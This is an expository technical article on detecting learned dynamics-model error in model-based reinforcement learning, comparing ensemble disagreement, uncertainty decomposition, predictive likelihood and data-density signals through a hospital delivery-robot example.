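# Ensemble disagreement and out-of-distribution signals as detectors of model error in model-based reinforcement learning

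## What is a learned dynamics model, and what counts as its being wrong?

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to predict what its actions will do and uses the predictions to decide how to act. The learned predictor is called a dynamics model. At best, it is accurate in situations that resemble its training data, and an agent trying to do well will often leave those situations. Researchers therefore look for a warning signal, a number that indicates where the model's prediction is bad. Three candidates are the disagreement among several models trained for the same task, the likelihood the model assigned to what then happened, and the density of training data near the current situation. For each, it matters whether the signal follows the model's real error, how it fails, and whether anyone can prove a safety guarantee from it.

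### From states and actions to a fitted model

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial which actions bring reward. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a number, the reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ according to a transition distribution $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The past influences $s'$ only through the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent wants a policy with a high expected return

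$$\eta[\pi] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

For example, a wheeled robot might carry supplies along hospital corridors. Its state is its position, heading and wheel speeds, its actions are motor commands, and its reward is progress towards the destination minus a penalty for hitting anything. The transition distribution depends on the physics of motors, mass and tyre grip. Nobody gives the robot this distribution, so it drives for some hours, always on dry floors, and records what it did and what followed.

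Fitting a model to these records is ordinary supervised learning. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, did it in the standard way, choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded transitions most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

Their model was a neural network that output the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state, so it could represent random variation in the outcome as well as the typical outcome. They trained several such networks together as an ensemble. A world model is a dynamics model that also learns its own compressed state, the latent state, from observations such as camera images, though *RENEW* (2026) uses "world model" for any learned dynamics model.

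An agent can use the model to plan while it acts. Before each step, the robot runs many candidate command sequences through the model, adds up the reward the model predicts for each, and executes only the first command of the best one. It then observes where it ended up and plans again. This is model-predictive control. In a code example from Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planner draws 512 sequences of 15 actions, keeps the best tenth, draws new sequences around those, and runs this loop five times for every action it takes.

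The other use is to train a policy on rollouts, sequences in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the practice of state-of-the-art methods, which update the policy on imagined trajectories without querying the real environment. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports using a policy trained this way to race a real robot, the Mini Wheelbot, which is a small and unstable unicycle. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional model-predictive controller.

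A planner runs the model each time it makes a decision, so a warning signal can be checked then. A policy trained in imagination may never query the model again once it is deployed, though it can keep the biases it learned there, as the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. For such a policy, engineers have to either use the signal to screen the imagined data during training or keep the model running alongside the deployed policy just to monitor it.

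### One-step error and rollout error

The simplest measure of error compares a single prediction with a single outcome:

$$e(s,a) = \lVert \hat s' - s' \rVert .$$

If the model predicted that the robot would move 10 cm in a tenth of a second and it moved 12 cm, the one-step error is 2 cm. Some of that error may be chance, since even the true $p$ does not fix the outcome exactly. Theorists therefore often compare the two distributions, $p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)$ and $p(\cdot\mid s,a)$, by their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. This distance does not depend on which outcome happened to occur, but computing it requires $p$, which is unknown. As Frauenknecht and colleagues point out, an agent therefore cannot measure this mismatch directly and has to estimate it through a proxy, which is the role of the warning signals.

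Rollout error is the distance between the predicted and the real state after $h$ steps under the same actions. It contains the errors of all the earlier steps, because each prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Suppose that the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ along the route, and that two states a distance $d$ apart lead the model to predictions at most $Ld$ apart. Then the error after step $h+1$ obeys

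$$e_{h+1} \le L\,e_h + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 cm and 20 steps, the bound is 20 cm when $L=1$, about 1.9 m when $L=1.2$, and just under 5 cm when $L=0.8$. The same one-step accuracy can therefore be adequate or useless, depending on whether the dynamics pull nearby states together or push them apart. These are upper bounds, and real errors partly cancel. But the calculation assumes the same $\varepsilon$ at every step, which doesn't hold when a plan leads away from the training data.

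Error in the predicted return grows even faster. If the state error grows by $\varepsilon$ per step, its summed effect over $H$ steps grows like $H^2$. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives this quadratic dependence for latent models under smoothness assumptions, while errors in the reward model add up only linearly. The earlier bound of Janner and colleagues does not assume smoothness and has the same quadratic form, with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

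A mismatch, in the useful sense, is a difference between prediction and reality that is large enough to matter for the task. A 2 cm error in a robot's predicted position is harmless in the middle of an empty hall but may destroy the robot at the top of a staircase. The training objective treats these errors alike because it measures prediction accuracy, whereas the agent's goal is to maximize reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this discrepancy first among the limitations of model-based methods. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-step likelihood did not reliably correlate with control performance, and they note that a model can fit the average next observation and still rank the candidate actions in the wrong order. None of the three signals, as usually computed, takes the task into account.

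### Why the errors tend to flatter the plan

When an optimiser searches a learned model for high predicted return, it selects for errors that make the predicted return too high. Researchers call this model exploitation. In most of supervised learning, by contrast, a prediction error is equally likely to help or to hurt.

In the classic demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber (*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, 2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a Doom level. The player has to dodge fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. With the model's randomness set low, the agent survived 2,086 steps on average in the model but only 193 in the real game. An agent acting at random survived 210 steps in the real game. Adding randomness to the model made these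 movements unreliable. At the best setting, the score fell to 918 in the model and rose to 1,092 in the real game.

Part of the cause is that the planner or the new policy queries the model at the states it would itself visit, while the training data came from some other policy, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. The rest is selection, which produces overestimates even when the model's errors are unbiased. Suppose 512 candidate plans are equally good and the model misjudges each one's return by an independent, normally distributed amount. The plan that looks best will be overrated by about three standard deviations on average. Errors in a real model are correlated across similar plans, which makes the overestimate smaller but does not reverse it. If the hospital robot never took a corner fast during data collection, its model has to extrapolate how the tyres grip at speed,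 and the planner will favour the corners where the model overestimates that grip.

Exploitation can be defined by how far the real return falls short of the predicted return, or by how the model orders policies. Under the first definition, the shortfall is at most some amount $C$, and exploitation is mild when $C$ is small. The second is used in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), where a model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one has the strictly higher predicted return and the other has the strictly higher real return. The paper proves that, leaving aside degenerate cases, a model is exploitable on every sufficiently rich set of policies, including the set of all nearly optimal ones, unless it orders all policies exactly as the real environment does.

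This sounds worse than it is. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, which a robot's are not, a tiny reversal counts as much as a disastrous one, and a reversal may exist without any optimiser finding it. The same paper therefore asks how far ahead one can plan without a reversal larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, when the model is never further than $\delta$ from the truth in total variation and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds as long as

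$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the tolerance is one full step's reward and the model is within 1% of the truth everywhere, this gives an effective horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps would require a model within about 0.01% of the truth. The bound is tight only in the worst case.

The harm is often smaller in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The gaps were probably small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Janner and colleagues likewise avoided exploitation of model errors by combining an ensemble with short rollouts started from recorded states. Exploitation seems to be a constant tendency that does more damage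 as the horizon grows, so warnings of model error are most useful for methods that need long horizons.

### Before the action or after it

Disagreement depends only on $s$ and $a$. The agent feeds the current state and a candidate action to every ensemble member and measures how far apart the predictions are. Computing data density also requires only $s$ and $a$, along with the training data or a summary of it. The agent can therefore compute both measures before it acts, for any number of actions it never takes, and at every step of an imagined rollout. Frauenknecht and colleagues use this to stop a rollout as soon as the ensemble's uncertainty passes a threshold.

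Predictive likelihood is $p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$ evaluated at the next state that actually occurred. Because it requires an observed $s'$, it cannot be used to reject an action before the agent takes it or to screen an imagined step. Its advantage is that it tests the model's prediction against a real outcome.

Suppose the hospital robot reaches a stretch of floor that a cleaner has just mopped. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) notes that deployed robots rarely know a floor's friction in advance, and that friction changes with flooring material, cleaning and contamination. The robot is moving at 1 m/s and evaluates braking. Its state contains position, heading and wheel speeds, but not whether the floor is wet. It has braked from this speed in this corridor hundreds of times, so the density of data is high, and the ensemble members, all trained on those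 same dry stops, will probably agree. The robot brakes and slides. A tenth of a second later it is still moving almost as fast as before. The model gave this outcome very little probability, so the likelihood drops. The alarm is correct, but it comes after the robot has already travelled 10 cm into the wet patch.

In *An Adaptive Framework for Reliable Trajectory Following in Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2021), a robot arm slid a block across a table whose surface changed without warning. With a stiff controller, the arm easily detected a move onto a rougher surface but sometimes missed a move onto a smoother one. The researchers added an alarm that went off when the measured force differed too much from the force predicted by a model of the old surface. This alarm is an after-the-fact signal that applies a threshold to prediction error, which is closely related to likelihood.

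### How to score a warning signal

Comparing a signal with the model's real error requires test transitions for which both are known. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of these transitions by signal matches their order by error. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve measures how well the signal works as an alarm for wrong predictions. The experimenter first decides what counts as wrong, such as an error of more than 5 cm. Any alarm threshold then catches some share of the wrong predictions and falsely flags some share of the good ones. The curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher signal than a randomly chosen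 good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The area doesn't depend on how rare wrong predictions are. If one prediction in a hundred is wrong, an alarm that catches 90% of the wrong predictions and flags 10% of the good ones will still be false 11 times out of 12.

Both measures depend only on ranking, so multiplying the signal by ten changes neither. A robot deciding whether it can stop before the stairs also needs the scale to be right, and coverage tests that. The model gives an interval for each prediction, such as a stopping distance between 35 and 45 cm, and coverage is the fraction of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time.

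Coverage is an average, so it can be high even when the intervals often fail in the cases that matter. Suppose that 93 of every 100 stops are on dry floor, where the intervals hold 95% of the time, and 7 are on wet floor, where they hold 20% of the time. Overall coverage is then about 90%. Planning makes this problem harder because the robot acts on predictions for plans an optimiser selects, not for actions drawn at random from the test set. Wang and colleagues observe that good calibration on average does not establish good calibration on those plans.

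## How does an ensemble separate ignorance from noise?

The interval around a predicted stopping distance can be wide for two reasons. The outcome itself may vary, as when a robot braking on loose gravel stops at a slightly different point each time, and recording a thousand more stops would not change that. Or the model may have been trained on too few gravel stops to predict the distance accurately, in which case more recordings would help. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. A detector of model error needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, because a prediction of "between 35 and 45 cm" is correct if the stops do vary that much.

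### Building a probabilistic ensemble

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. An ordinary regression network outputs one number, and training minimises its squared error, so the network has no output for how far off it usually is. Their networks, like the model of Janner and colleagues, output a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, where $x$ here stands for the state and action together. For a Gaussian, making the observed outcome $y$ as probable as possible means minimising the negative log-likelihood

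$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\log\sigma^2_\theta(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma^2_\theta(x)}+\text{constant}.$$

The first term penalises a large variance, while the second penalises errors, though less as the variance grows. For a given mean, the two balance when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error at similar inputs, so the variance output in effect predicts the network's training error. Where data are plentiful and the mean fits well, the remaining error is noise.

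An ensemble consists of several such networks, usually five, trained on the same task. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order. Because the training loss has many local minima, the networks end up as different functions. The training loss forces these functions to roughly agree near the training data, but not far from it.

Some researchers also vary the training data using the bootstrap. Each network gets its own dataset, made by drawing $N$ times with replacement from the $N$ recorded transitions, so it sees only about 63% of the distinct transitions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse, and that random initialization and shuffling were enough. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used the bootstrap in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Some later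 work uses it and some does not.

Chua and colleagues applied this approach to planning in a method called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of five networks. That network simulates the particle step by step to the end of the plan, drawing each next state from the Gaussian it predicts. The planner picks the sequence with the highest average reward across particles. On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, PETS matched two leading methods that learn without a dynamics model, using 8 times less data than one and 125 times less than the other.

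That success is little evidence that disagreement works as a warning signal, because the planner averages over both kinds of uncertainty without measuring either. When Chua and colleagues compared versions of the method, the full probabilistic ensemble did best overall, but a single network with a variance output came second, ahead of an ensemble of networks without variance outputs.

### Splitting the variance

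The split treats the $M$ members as equally likely descriptions of the environment. To sample a prediction, one picks a member at random and then draws from its Gaussian. For member $m$, the expected value of $y^2$ is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives the total variance:

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right)-\bar\mu^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

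The law of total variance splits the ensemble's predictive variance into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies the same split to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over the weights instead of an ensemble's few trained copies.

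Suppose five members predict the hospital robot's speed just after a motor command. On a familiar stretch of corridor, their means are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The aleatoric part is $0.3^2=0.09$. The means deviate from their average of 1.0 by 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, so the epistemic part is $0.10/5=0.02$, and ignorance makes up 18% of the total. On a corner that the robot has never taken fast, the means are 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 2.0 and 0.5. Their average is still 1.0, so a user who saw only the average prediction could not distinguish the two situations. The aleatoric part is also still 0.09, but the epistemic part is now $2.06/5=0.412$, or 82% of the total.

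Five members give only a rough estimate of the variance. If their means were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the variance would be about 70% of the variance. The gap between 0.02 and 0.412 is far too large to be sampling error, but a gap between 0.02 and 0.03 could easily be.

In one version of PETS, each particle stays with the same network throughout a rollout. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the average variance among particles that share a network, and epistemic uncertainty is the variance between the networks' averages. In the other version, particles switch networks at every step, so they cannot be grouped this way. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, also switch particles between networks, so they add a second rollout that propagates the mean predictions without sampled noise, and measure disagreement along it.

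### The same split in entropy

Variance describes a distribution poorly when it has more than one peak. Depeweg and colleagues therefore gave a second version of the split based on entropy, $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is that makes no assumption about its shape. With $p_m$ for member $m$'s distribution over the next state,

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(s';m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

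The last term is the mutual information between the next state and the identity of the ensemble member. It measures how much observing the next state would reveal, on average, about which member is right. If all the members predict the same distribution, the observation reveals nothing about which is right, so the term is zero however noisy the outcome is. The term is also the expected gain in knowledge from trying an action, so it is often used to guide exploration.

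Mutual information can't exceed $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of ensemble members. For five members, the limit is 1.61 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Once the members' predictions stop overlapping, one observation is enough to identify which member it came from. Moving the predictions further apart then increases the variance of their means, which has no upper limit, but not the mutual information. Mutual information can therefore rank states well but fail to distinguish large errors from much larger ones.

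Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on "wet-chicken", a small simulated system with noisy and abrupt dynamics, using 7,500 transitions from random exploration. Data were scarcest in the bottom right corner of the state space, but the epistemic term was highest in the top right. An agent that crosses the top edge returns abruptly to the bottom, and a model needs more data to learn this jump than the simple bounce at the bottom edge. Total uncertainty didn't identify the top right corner. When they chose new training points by the epistemic term, the test log-likelihood reached 1.18, compared with 0.57 for total uncertainty. On another toy problem, where both quantities rose in the same place, the choice between them made almost no difference.

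These experiments used small problems and Bayesian neural networks, so the numbers don't carry over to ensembles of large networks. But the wet-chicken result is a reason to expect that a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty contains information that a count of nearby data points does not.

### Scores for disagreement

Published methods reduce the members' outputs to a single number in several ways, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

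The simplest score is the variance of the means,

$$\frac1M\sum_m\lVert\mu_m-\bar\mu\rVert^2 ,$$

which *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used as a reward for visiting poorly understood states. It works with members that have no variance output. Vlastelica and colleagues add the variance of the members' predicted variances, so that disagreement about the amount of noise also counts, although the two terms have different units.

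Another option is the largest pairwise distance,

$$\max_{j,k}\lVert\mu_j-\mu_k\rVert .$$

One outlying member is enough to raise this score, which makes it cautious. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the members' predicted rewards in a bargaining game, because this worked better there than using differences between predicted transitions. The exact form may not matter much in practice, because *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found the ensemble's standard deviation statistically very similar to the pairwise score of an earlier method by Kidambi and colleagues.

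*MOPO* (2020), a method for learning a policy from a fixed dataset, used the largest predicted standard deviation,

$$\max_m\lVert\sigma_m\rVert .$$

This score does not compare the members. It is high wherever any member predicts a lot of noise, even where every member has learned the dynamics well. Yet MOPO reports that penalties based on learned variance did about as well as disagreement on standard benchmarks and better on tasks that required going outside the training data. This is probably because the standard simulated tasks are deterministic. With no noise to learn, the predicted variance can only reflect the network's own fitting error, which is close to what a detector should measure. On a real robot with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, this advantage would shrink or disappear.

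Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, compare one member with all the others. Their method, masked model-based actor-critic, draws each imagined transition from a randomly chosen member $k$. It merges the remaining members into a single Gaussian $p_{-k}$, using the mixture mean and variance given above, and computes

$$u_k(s,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p_{-k}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big].$$

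The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly the second distribution approximates the first. The same state can get a low score when the member making the prediction is close to the others and a high score when it is an outlier. This suits the method, which has to decide whether to keep that particular imagined transition. It ranks each batch by score and trains the policy on the lower-scoring transitions, so only the order of the scores matters.

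In a noisy version of half-cheetah, one-versus-rest led to better policies than comparing the member with the whole ensemble, including itself. It also outperformed a score based on how unlikely the sampled transition was under the ensemble. This evidence comes from one environment and is indirect, because Pan and colleagues measured the resulting policy's reward, not how well each score tracked the model's error.

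The KL divergence compares only two distributions, and the result depends on which comes first, as *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) points out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats all the members alike:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=H\Big[\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Big]-\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m].$$

This is exactly the mutual information from the entropy split. The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no closed formula, so in continuous spaces *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) replaced the usual entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, $-\log\int p^2$, which does have one for such mixtures. The resulting score is called the Jensen–Rényi divergence.

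The table shows the scores for the two predictions from the corridor example and for a third case, which has the same means as the familiar stretch but a tenth of the noise.

| Score | Familiar stretch (noise 0.3) | Fast corner (noise 0.3) | Familiar means, noise 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of means | 0.02 | 0.412 | 0.02 |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
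| One-versus-rest, lowest to highest member | 0.01 to 0.31 | 0.54 to 2.91 | 1.20 to 3.22 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.51 |

If the variance outputs stay at 0.3 in the fast corner, the largest predicted standard deviation fails to flag it. The other scores are all higher in the corner than on the familiar stretch, but they differ on the last column. There, the variance of means is as low as on the familiar stretch, while the divergences are higher than in the corner. A gap of 0.2 m/s between two members' predictions is physically small, but it is large relative to their predicted error if that is only 0.03 m/s for each. The physical spread is the more useful score for keeping a robot away from a staircase. A divergence is more useful for finding where the predictions contradict each other, and so where a new observation would be most informative.

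### Where the split breaks

The discussion so far assumes that the predicted variance is correct, but the loss constrains it only at the training points. Chua and colleagues found that on unfamiliar states it sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity. They kept it between the lowest and highest variance found on the training data, which helped their planner significantly. These bounds prevent absurd values but can't make the variance correct far from the data, so the aleatoric estimate there is unreliable, as is any score that divides by it, such as a divergence.

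The variance output can also be wrong in regions the training data covers. It is fitted to the mean's remaining error, whether that error comes from real randomness or from a network too simple to represent the dynamics, so some model inadequacy is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. The loss can make such an error persist, because its gradient with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. Once a network has assigned a large variance to a region, the points there have little effect on its mean. An overfitted network, by contrast, has almost no error on its training data and so learns a variance that is too small.

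Gaussian ensemble members can also agree on a poor prediction when the outcome has several distinct possibilities. One of Depeweg and colleagues' test problems sets $y$ to $10\sin x$ or $10\cos x$ with equal probability, plus a little noise. At $x=0$, the outcome is close to 0 or close to 10, and the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. With enough data, every member will converge on this Gaussian, so disagreement will be almost zero even though the value they all predict as most likely almost never occurs. Chua and colleagues accept the Gaussian only by assuming that the randomness has a single peak.

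For more flexible outputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest networks that output a mixture of Gaussians. Depeweg and colleagues feed an extra random input into the network, which lets it learn outcome distributions of almost any shape. However, the data may not determine how much variation to attribute to the random input and how much to uncertain weights. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) showed that such a network, trained in a common way, can reconstruct its training data well and still split the variation inaccurately between the two.

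Hidden variables cause the most trouble in robotics. Suppose the hospital robot's records include wet floors after all. Of every 100 stops, 90 were on dry floor and took 40 cm, and 10 were on wet floor and took 120 cm, but the state does not include wetness. The members will all learn the same mean of 48 cm and standard deviation of 24 cm, so they will agree. The ensemble will attribute the whole spread to chance, and more records of the same kind won't change that. Adding a sensor that detects water would remove the spread.

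### Can the two parts be separated at all?

The wet floor shows that the label depends on what the model can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is random for most purposes but partly predictable for someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. The distinction is therefore unambiguous only relative to a given model. Most researchers on either side of the debate would probably accept this. *JUCAL* (2026), which keeps the distinction and calibrates both kinds of uncertainty together for classifiers, also says that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

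*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two categories can hold. It proposes definitions based on decisions instead. *Position* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. Its main evidence comes from image classifiers, including an ensemble trained on ImageNet photographs. Their estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement among human labellers.

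Ensemble disagreement unavoidably reflects some noise as well as ignorance. If a member effectively estimates its mean from $n$ similar transitions with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate has a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. With 100 transitions, that is 0.0009 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.09 when the standard deviation is 3. Disagreement, measured as variance, is a hundred times larger in the second case although the amount of data is the same. The model is less certain there, so the higher score isn't wrong, but it doesn't measure missing data alone.

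*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found a rank correlation of up to 0.45 on ImageNet between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the methods' epistemic estimates. Some correlation therefore seems inevitable, but far less than the usual ensemble split produces. The paper obtained reasonably accurate and much less correlated estimates of the two uncertainties by computing them at different places in the network. It took the aleatoric estimate from the output and the epistemic one from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data.

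It isn't clear how much of this applies to dynamics models. A classifier derives both parts from the same class scores, whereas a Gaussian dynamics model at least has separate outputs for the mean and the variance. The classifier results may therefore overstate the problem, but the $\sigma^2/n$ effect applies to both kinds of model.

The most fundamental objection is to defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data would reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) bases its proof on an outcome that depends entirely on a hidden fact with two equally likely values, about which the training data carry no information. Suppose a new hospital wing has one of two equally likely floor coatings, and the robot has driven only in the old wing. The mutual information for braking in the new wing is $\log 2$, and it stays at that value however long the robot drives in the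 old one. A single stop in the new wing brings it to zero. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot be defined both as mutual information and as the part that vanishes with more training data.

This objection matters little when disagreement is used as a warning signal. Disagreement that persists because the robot never visits the new wing is a correct warning, and the usual definition still holds if "more data" means data from the state and action in question. The objection matters more for an agent that explores, which must determine whether the data it can actually collect will resolve the disagreement.

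An inexact split can still help a planner. Vlastelica and colleagues built a maze in which an agent has to cross lava by one of three bridges, the shortest of which is exposed to random gusts of wind. During data collection, their planner gave a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, which sent the agent to unfamiliar places without trapping it at the windy bridge. Afterwards, the planner penalised aleatoric uncertainty and reached the goal in up to 96% of runs, compared with 58% for a planner that used the same trained model but only averaged over particles, as PETS does. They designed the maze to isolate the two kinds of uncertainty, and the model had seen data from all parts of it before the test. The result therefore supports the noise estimate in regions the model has seen, but doesn't show how far disagreement can be trusted beyond the training data.

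## What do predictive likelihood and data density measure?

Unlike disagreement, predictive likelihood and data density do not require several models. Both are related to model error, but neither measures it directly.

### Likelihood and the standardised residual

Once the robot has acted and observed $s'$, it can evaluate the model's training loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood given earlier, on that one transition. For a single state variable, this is

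$$-\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{z^2}{2}+\log\sigma+\frac{\log 2\pi}{2},\qquad z=\frac{s'-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The standardised residual $z$ is the prediction error divided by the model's predicted standard deviation. If the noise is Gaussian and the model has both mean and variance right, $|z|$ exceeds 3 about once in 370 predictions. With $d$ independent variables, the sum of the squared residuals follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$, so an engineer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. The calculation takes almost no extra computation if the model has already made its prediction.

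Because of the $\log\sigma$ term, likelihood and the standardised residual can rank transitions differently. Suppose the hospital robot's stopping distance has a standard deviation of 2 cm on smooth floor and 10 cm on gravel, and the model has learned both correctly. The average negative log-likelihood is 2.1 on smooth floor and 3.7 on gravel, so an ordinary gravel stop scores about the same as a smooth-floor stop that missed the prediction by two standard deviations. The standardised residual removes this difference, so it is better for detecting model error when noise levels vary.

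Both quantities depend on $\sigma$ being right. Suppose the true noise is 2 cm and the alarm sounds when $|z|>3$. If the model overestimates $\sigma$ as 10 cm, only errors above 30 cm trigger the alarm, and a systematic error of 10 cm gives $|z|$ of around 1, which looks normal. If it underestimates $\sigma$ as 1 cm, the alarm sounds for errors above 3 cm, which ordinary noise exceeds in 13% of stops.

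*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that a single model's predicted variance also includes the model's own errors, which makes overestimates a particular problem. If a network is bad at predicting stops on gravel, its residuals there will still look normal relative to the variance it predicts.

Likelihood, then, measures error beyond what the model's predicted variance accounts for. On the fast corner from the earlier example, the two parts of the ensemble's variance together give a standard deviation of 0.71 m/s. If the robot ends up at 0.2 m/s instead of the predicted 1.0 m/s, the error is 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 for the same error on the familiar stretch. The ensemble's high variance on the corner was a correct warning, but someone who looked only at likelihood would conclude that the ensemble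 predicted the corner better.

A single outcome is also weak evidence. A constant bias of half a standard deviation is undetectable in one residual. Averaging 36 independent residuals puts the bias three standard errors from zero but delays detection by 36 steps.

Likelihood can be used before acting if the next state is sampled from the model rather than observed. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a score that samples a next state from one ensemble member, computes that state's log-likelihood under every member, and takes the variance of those log-likelihoods. Because the score uses no real outcome, it is another measure of ensemble disagreement.

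### Four ways to estimate how familiar a state is

The most direct method keeps the training data and measures the distance $R_k$ from the current state and action, $x=(s,a)$, to the $k$-th nearest recorded point. A ball of that radius contains $k$ of the $N$ points, so the density is roughly

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k}{N\,V_d\,R_k(x)^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Ranking points by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by this density estimate. The cost is a search through the stored data for every query, which special indexes and graphics processors make much faster. The formula also shows how badly distance behaves in many dimensions. Halving the typical distance takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is about 8 million times as much for the 23 numbers that describe state and action in half-cheetah. Real trajectories fill only a small part of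 that space, so the true figure is less hopeless.

A kernel estimate instead places a smooth bump $K_h$, with width $h$ and total volume 1, on every recorded point and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1N\sum_j K_h(x-x_j).$$

The bandwidth $h$ determines how close a recorded transition must be to the query to contribute noticeably to the density estimate. If $h$ is too small, every new state looks unfamiliar, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths over real gaps in the data. Computing the sum directly requires going through all $N$ points for each query.

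Both methods assume that the distance between two vectors is a meaningful measure of how different they are. That distance depends on how a metre of position is weighted against a radian of heading. Engineers usually divide each variable by its spread in the data. This puts the variables on a common scale, but it gives the robot's position along the corridor the same weight as its speed, even though this position hardly affects braking.

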